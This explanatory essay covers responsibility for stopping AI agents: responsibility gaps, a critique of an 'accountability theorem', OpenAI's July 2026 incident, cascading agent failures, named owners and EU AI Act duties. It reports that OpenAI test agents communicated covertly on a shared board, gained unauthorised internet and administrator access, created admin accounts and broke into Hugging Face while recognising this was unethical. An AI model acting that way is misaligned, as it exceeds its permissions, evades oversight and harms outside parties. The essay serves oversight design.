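These studies measured judgments about responsibility, and a person who accepts responsibility in a questionnaire may still leave a 2:00 a.m. alert to a colleague. They also didn't vary the number of human supervisors, so they can't show whether five people watching one agent would be less likely to step in than one person.

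Experiments on simulated people don't settle that question either. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) tested diffusion of responsibility with language-model agents in groups of two, three and six. With one agent design, the share that took responsibility fell from 100% to 62% and then 38% as the groups grew, while with another it stayed near 100% in every group. Because the result depended on the agents' design, it is a poor guide to what engineers would do.

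Teams of AI agents can also suffer from diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studied agents that built software to decide whether intensive-care patients should receive treatment for sepsis or go home. It recorded whether any agent tested the combined system, whether any discovered that the system could harm patients, and whether those that did then tried to fix the harm, deflected it, rationalized it or ignored it. It also tested remedies, including designating one agent as safety lead. The same scoring would work for human teams and would distinguish people who never noticed a problem from people who noticed it and left it to someone else.

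### When nobody seems responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that a machine that learns after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

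Even when every participant is human, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result of a decision. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the "problem of many hands" in government, where many officials contribute to a decision. In the overnight move, a developer set the permissions, a manager approved the schedule, a supplier wrote the faulty tally and the engineer approved the deletion. Each contribution may seem too small to blame for the loss of 12,000 records.

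The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite mistake, which is to blame the nearest human for a complex system's failure when that person had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

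These accounts imply different remedies. A company with the problem of many hands needs records of who decided what, while one with a crumple zone needs to move responsibility back towards the people who designed the job. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci also divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, so a gap in it resembles the problem of the five people and the alert.

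Some philosophers, including Peter Königs, have questioned whether responsibility gaps are a problem. A company can compensate its customers and correct its procedures without establishing that any individual deserves punishment.

### The accountability theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that a responsibility gap is mathematically unavoidable in some groups of people and agents. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and agents keep reacting to one another. For example, a copying agent might report to a checking agent, which reports to the engineer, whose replies change what the copying agent does next.

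A method of dividing responsibility among the members must satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share can't exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share must reach some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

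The theorem measures an agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside the range its supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *A* be the lowest autonomy of any agent in the loop, and *n* the number of members in the smallest such loop. A lemma states that no member can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. The foreseeability axiom then limits each share to 1 − *A*, so all the shares together can't exceed *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is possible only if

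*A* ≤ 1 − 1/*n*

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If autonomy is 0.8, each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility and the three together at most 0.6. The remaining 0.4 belongs to nobody. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, more audits or oversight boards can't close this gap unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. The theorem doesn't apply if people review the agents' work but the agents don't react to the reviews, because then there is no loop.

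The threshold rises as more people join the loop. With autonomy still at 0.8, five people could hold all the responsibility between them, at 0.2 each. The theorem would therefore no longer apply if the company added two people, but doing so would make Thompson's problem worse and might encourage each person to wait for the others to act.

### Where the theorem fails

A more basic problem with the lemma is that its proof limits how much information a member has about the outcome, then treats this as a limit on the probability the member could assign to it. Suppose that 95% of unattended deletions of a certain kind lose records. An engineer who knows this rate but nothing about tonight's agent can still foresee a loss with 95% probability, although the lemma would allow only 20%. Three members who know the rate could have shares totaling up to 2.85, so their shares could easily add up to 1.

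The appendix contains a more careful inequality for a pair of members, which includes the outcome's base rate (how often it happens anyway). The lemma omits this term, and restoring it would limit the theorem to fairly unlikely outcomes.

The foreseeability axiom creates a responsibility gap for unlikely outcomes even when no AI is involved. If three engineers knowingly run a job with a 1% chance of destroying every record, and it does, the axiom limits their combined responsibility to at most 3%. But how likely a harm was is different from how much someone is to blame for it, and most people would hold the engineers fully responsible for taking the gamble.

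Legal rules often conflict with the axioms too. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it couldn't have foreseen the defect. Under joint and several liability, each of three firms that caused the same harm can owe the victim the full amount, so their liabilities add up to three times the harm, though the victim collects the amount only once. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint liability as a precedent for sharing responsibility in groups, and accept that their result no longer holds if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome. A court can therefore award the company's customers compensation even if the theorem leaves 40% of the moral responsibility unassigned.

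It is also unclear whether any ordinary agent would cross the threshold. Autonomy of 0.8 means the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve at least 80% of the time, or in at least 960 of its 1,200 tool calls. The engineer would approve nearly all the calls in the overnight move. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hypothetical examples also fall below the threshold, with autonomy of 0.175 in the medical one and 0.621 in the trading one. They also checked the formula on 3,000 computer-generated groups, which tests whether the model is consistent but not whether it describes real organizations.

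The theorem therefore doesn't prove that accountability for agents is impossible. The loops it describes still matter, because an agent that adapts to its reviewer during a decision makes it harder to work out who caused what. A company could have the agent submit a fixed plan, let the engineer accept or refuse it, and log any revised plan separately.

### Warnings without action at OpenAI

Several warnings preceded the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives dates for them.

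| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The problem continued in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
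| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline and blocked the known routes, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unexpected behaviour by agents in the same kind of test | It investigated and stopped the tests |
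| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It concluded that its agents were probably involved and told Hugging Face |

On-call staff decided not to stop the test two weeks before the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI understood its own role only a week after the compromise ended. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

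The timeline fits other explanations at least as well as diffusion of responsibility. On 27 June people considered whether to stop the agent and made the wrong decision. In early July the main problem seems to have been that information hadn't reached the leaders in charge of incident response. They didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although a team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. Only the events of May resemble the intercom experiment, and the report doesn't explain what the team that saw the activity thought it was supposed to do.

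Making one person responsible for stopping the agent would help if everyone had been waiting for someone else to do it. It wouldn't correct that person's bad judgment, and it would help with missing information only if all the reports went to that person.

OpenAI's changes partly address all of these possibilities. The company is defining which teams must respond and who can decide to pause or end an activity. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

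The pause rule is probably the most valuable change because staff would need a reason to continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Taking an hour to notify staff and decide what to do would have been fast enough in that case, but it would be far too slow to prevent a deletion 90 seconds away.

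The incident also leaves no obvious responsibility gap. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to describing the AI as having gone "rogue". No person directed each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, but people chose to test advanced hacking, reduced the safeguards and relied on containment that failed. Investigators can start with those decisions. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena.

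### Why controlling each agent doesn't control the group

OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 took part in the attack. During its busiest period, more than 90% of the 533 agents on the board quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group.

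Unlike the people in the intercom experiment, who held back when they thought others were present, these agents were drawn by the presence of others into something most of them might never have started alone. Wijk and colleagues also found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active.

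A test of a single agent can miss this, because it measures how often an agent starts something harmful and not how many others would follow. Suppose that each agent that joins an activity brings in *R* others on average. While *R* is below 1, one agent that starts by itself leads to an average total of

1/(1 − *R*)

agents. If *R* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *R* is 0.9, it is 10. Once *R* is above 1, the activity can keep growing until no agents are left to join. An agent that starts trouble once in 10,000 runs may seem safe enough, but a company that runs 10,000 of them should expect about one start, and *R* determines whether the result is one misbehaving agent or thousands.

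Agents can also set off a cascade without communicating or doing anything forbidden. Suppose the overnight move leaves 12,000 customers out of the new system. A billing agent finds no account for them and cancels their subscriptions. A support agent sees the cancellations and closes their open complaints. A third agent deletes files that belong to closed accounts. Each follows its instructions correctly and may have an owner who sees nothing wrong, and these three agents will continue even if the engineer stops the copying agent.

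Agents are also harder to stop when there are many of them. If each attempt to stop an agent works 99% of the time, an operator who tries to stop 1,200 agents should expect 12 to keep running. At 99.9%, about one would keep running on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 30%. Any agent still running with access to a shared message board could also bring in new agents.

An operator of a group of agents needs a way to stop whatever connects them, as well as a way to stop each agent. OpenAI's responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. A complete list of what is running is just as important. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the family of internal models was shut down, but they later found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

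In the overnight move, the company could freeze any account whose record is missing, so that no agent can cancel, close or delete anything connected to it until someone restores the record. Because all the agents share this data, the freeze would interrupt the cascade even if nobody had predicted which agent would react next.

### A named owner with the power to stop

The simplest remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to give each agent one named owner at any time. Everyone should know that it is the owner's job to decide whether to stop the agent, and an alert should go to the owner by name. Other people can also have the ability to stop it.

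A single owner may be asleep or out of reach, so the company also needs a backup. Alerting both at once could again leave it unclear whose job it is to respond. The system should instead alert the engineer, wait 60 seconds for an acknowledgement and then tell the backup, "The engineer has not answered, and this is now yours." If each answers 90% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one will answer 99% of the time. The handover takes a minute, so the harness should hold the deletion in the meantime.

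A group of agents also needs an owner. In the cascade, the billing agent's owner may not know that the copying agent has failed, so someone must be able to pause all four agents without first getting their four owners to agree.

Making someone responsible for stopping an agent is useless if they can't stop it. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, "Assign responsibility only where control exists". Jarmak distinguishes an effective review from an advisory one, in which the software can continue even after a reviewer records a rejection. The company can check which kind it has before the move by having the engineer refuse a harmless test command and seeing whether the command still runs.

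The owner needs permission to stop the agent without calling a manager, access to the systems where the stop takes effect, and enough time to use both. If an engineer needs 220 seconds to respond and a scheduled deletion leaves only 90, the person who scheduled it without a hold should be answerable, not the engineer.

Real incidents suggest that people often lack the clear authority or technical ability to stop an AI system. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI and retained 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked clear authority in cases such as fraud and biased risk scores, and the technical ability to stop the system in cases involving physical harm or agents. The cases come from a public database, so they overrepresent failures that attracted attention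 and may omit systems that operators stopped early.

Rehearsals can expose both kinds of problem. The company could run an unannounced drill on a copy of its systems and time each step from the alert to the last tool call. Some drills should happen when the owner is unavailable, and others should involve several connected agents. The team should also practise restarting, because an engineer who doesn't know how to resume the move safely will be reluctant to stop it. A drill on when to stop would have helped OpenAI's on-call staff more than a drill on how to stop.

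### What the law requires

Few laws specify who must stop an AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and company frameworks and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state.

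These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, this delayed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 14 applies to systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Even then, it may not cover the overnight move. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes recruitment agents as high-risk, but not agents that write code and manage infrastructure, which are the closest match to this case. The risk category depends mainly on a system's purpose, so an agent that can destroy 200,000 customer records may not count as high-risk.

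Another provision, Article 26, requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organizations must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who in the organization may order the suspension, what evidence is enough or when use can resume. A company could comply by naming someone in a document and still leave that person unsure whether to suspend the system.

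Perez would add a duty to maintain working stops at every point where an operator can halt an agent, emergency powers over the computing infrastructure, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. A duty to hold rehearsals would fit well with the duty to maintain stops, since a regulator can check the date and result of a drill more easily than the quality of oversight. But emergency powers could do harm if officials misuse them. For example, a regulator that stops an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave doctors unable to use the old system or the new one.

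### The overseer who only absorbs the blame

Critics can reply that naming an owner creates the crumple zone Elish described, where the company gets someone to blame but the agent is no easier to stop. The experiments on AI teams strengthen this objection, because they show that people tend to blame the human more than the AI. An owner worn down by hundreds of approval requests would be especially easy to blame.

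DeBardeleben's argument explains part of the temptation to make one employee liable. An agent has no career or reputation to lose, so the people and organizations around it always bear the consequences of its mistakes. Liability can improve an organization's behaviour only if the organization responds by adopting controls that work before the agent acts. Shifting liability onto one employee gives the people who decide what the agent can do less reason to adopt those controls.

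The objection holds for owners who lack authority, access or time. That isn't a reason for a company to have no owner, because five unnamed people with the power to stop an agent may be no more effective than one. The company can reduce the unfairness by letting owners refuse the job when the means of stopping the agent don't work, recording each refusal, and making any manager who overrules one responsible for the result. This also brings the job closer to satisfying the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which naming an owner in a document can't do by itself.

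Researchers could measure whether naming an owner improves control or only concentrates blame. They could give teams of five engineers a copy of the overnight move and a fault to catch. Half the teams would have one member named as the owner. For half the teams with an owner and half of those without, the stop command would work immediately. The rest would need approval from a manager who takes ten minutes to answer. The researchers would record whether each team prevented the deletion, then ask outsiders who don't know the team's powers how much they blame each member. To detect a rise in successful stops from 70% to 85%, they would need about 120 teams in each of the four groups.

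If named owners prevented more deletions when the stop worked, companies would have good reason to appoint them. If naming an owner made no difference to the deletions but moved most of the blame onto that person, the critics would be right. The result might well depend on whether the stop works, in which case a regulator that requires a named overseer should first require proof of a working stop.
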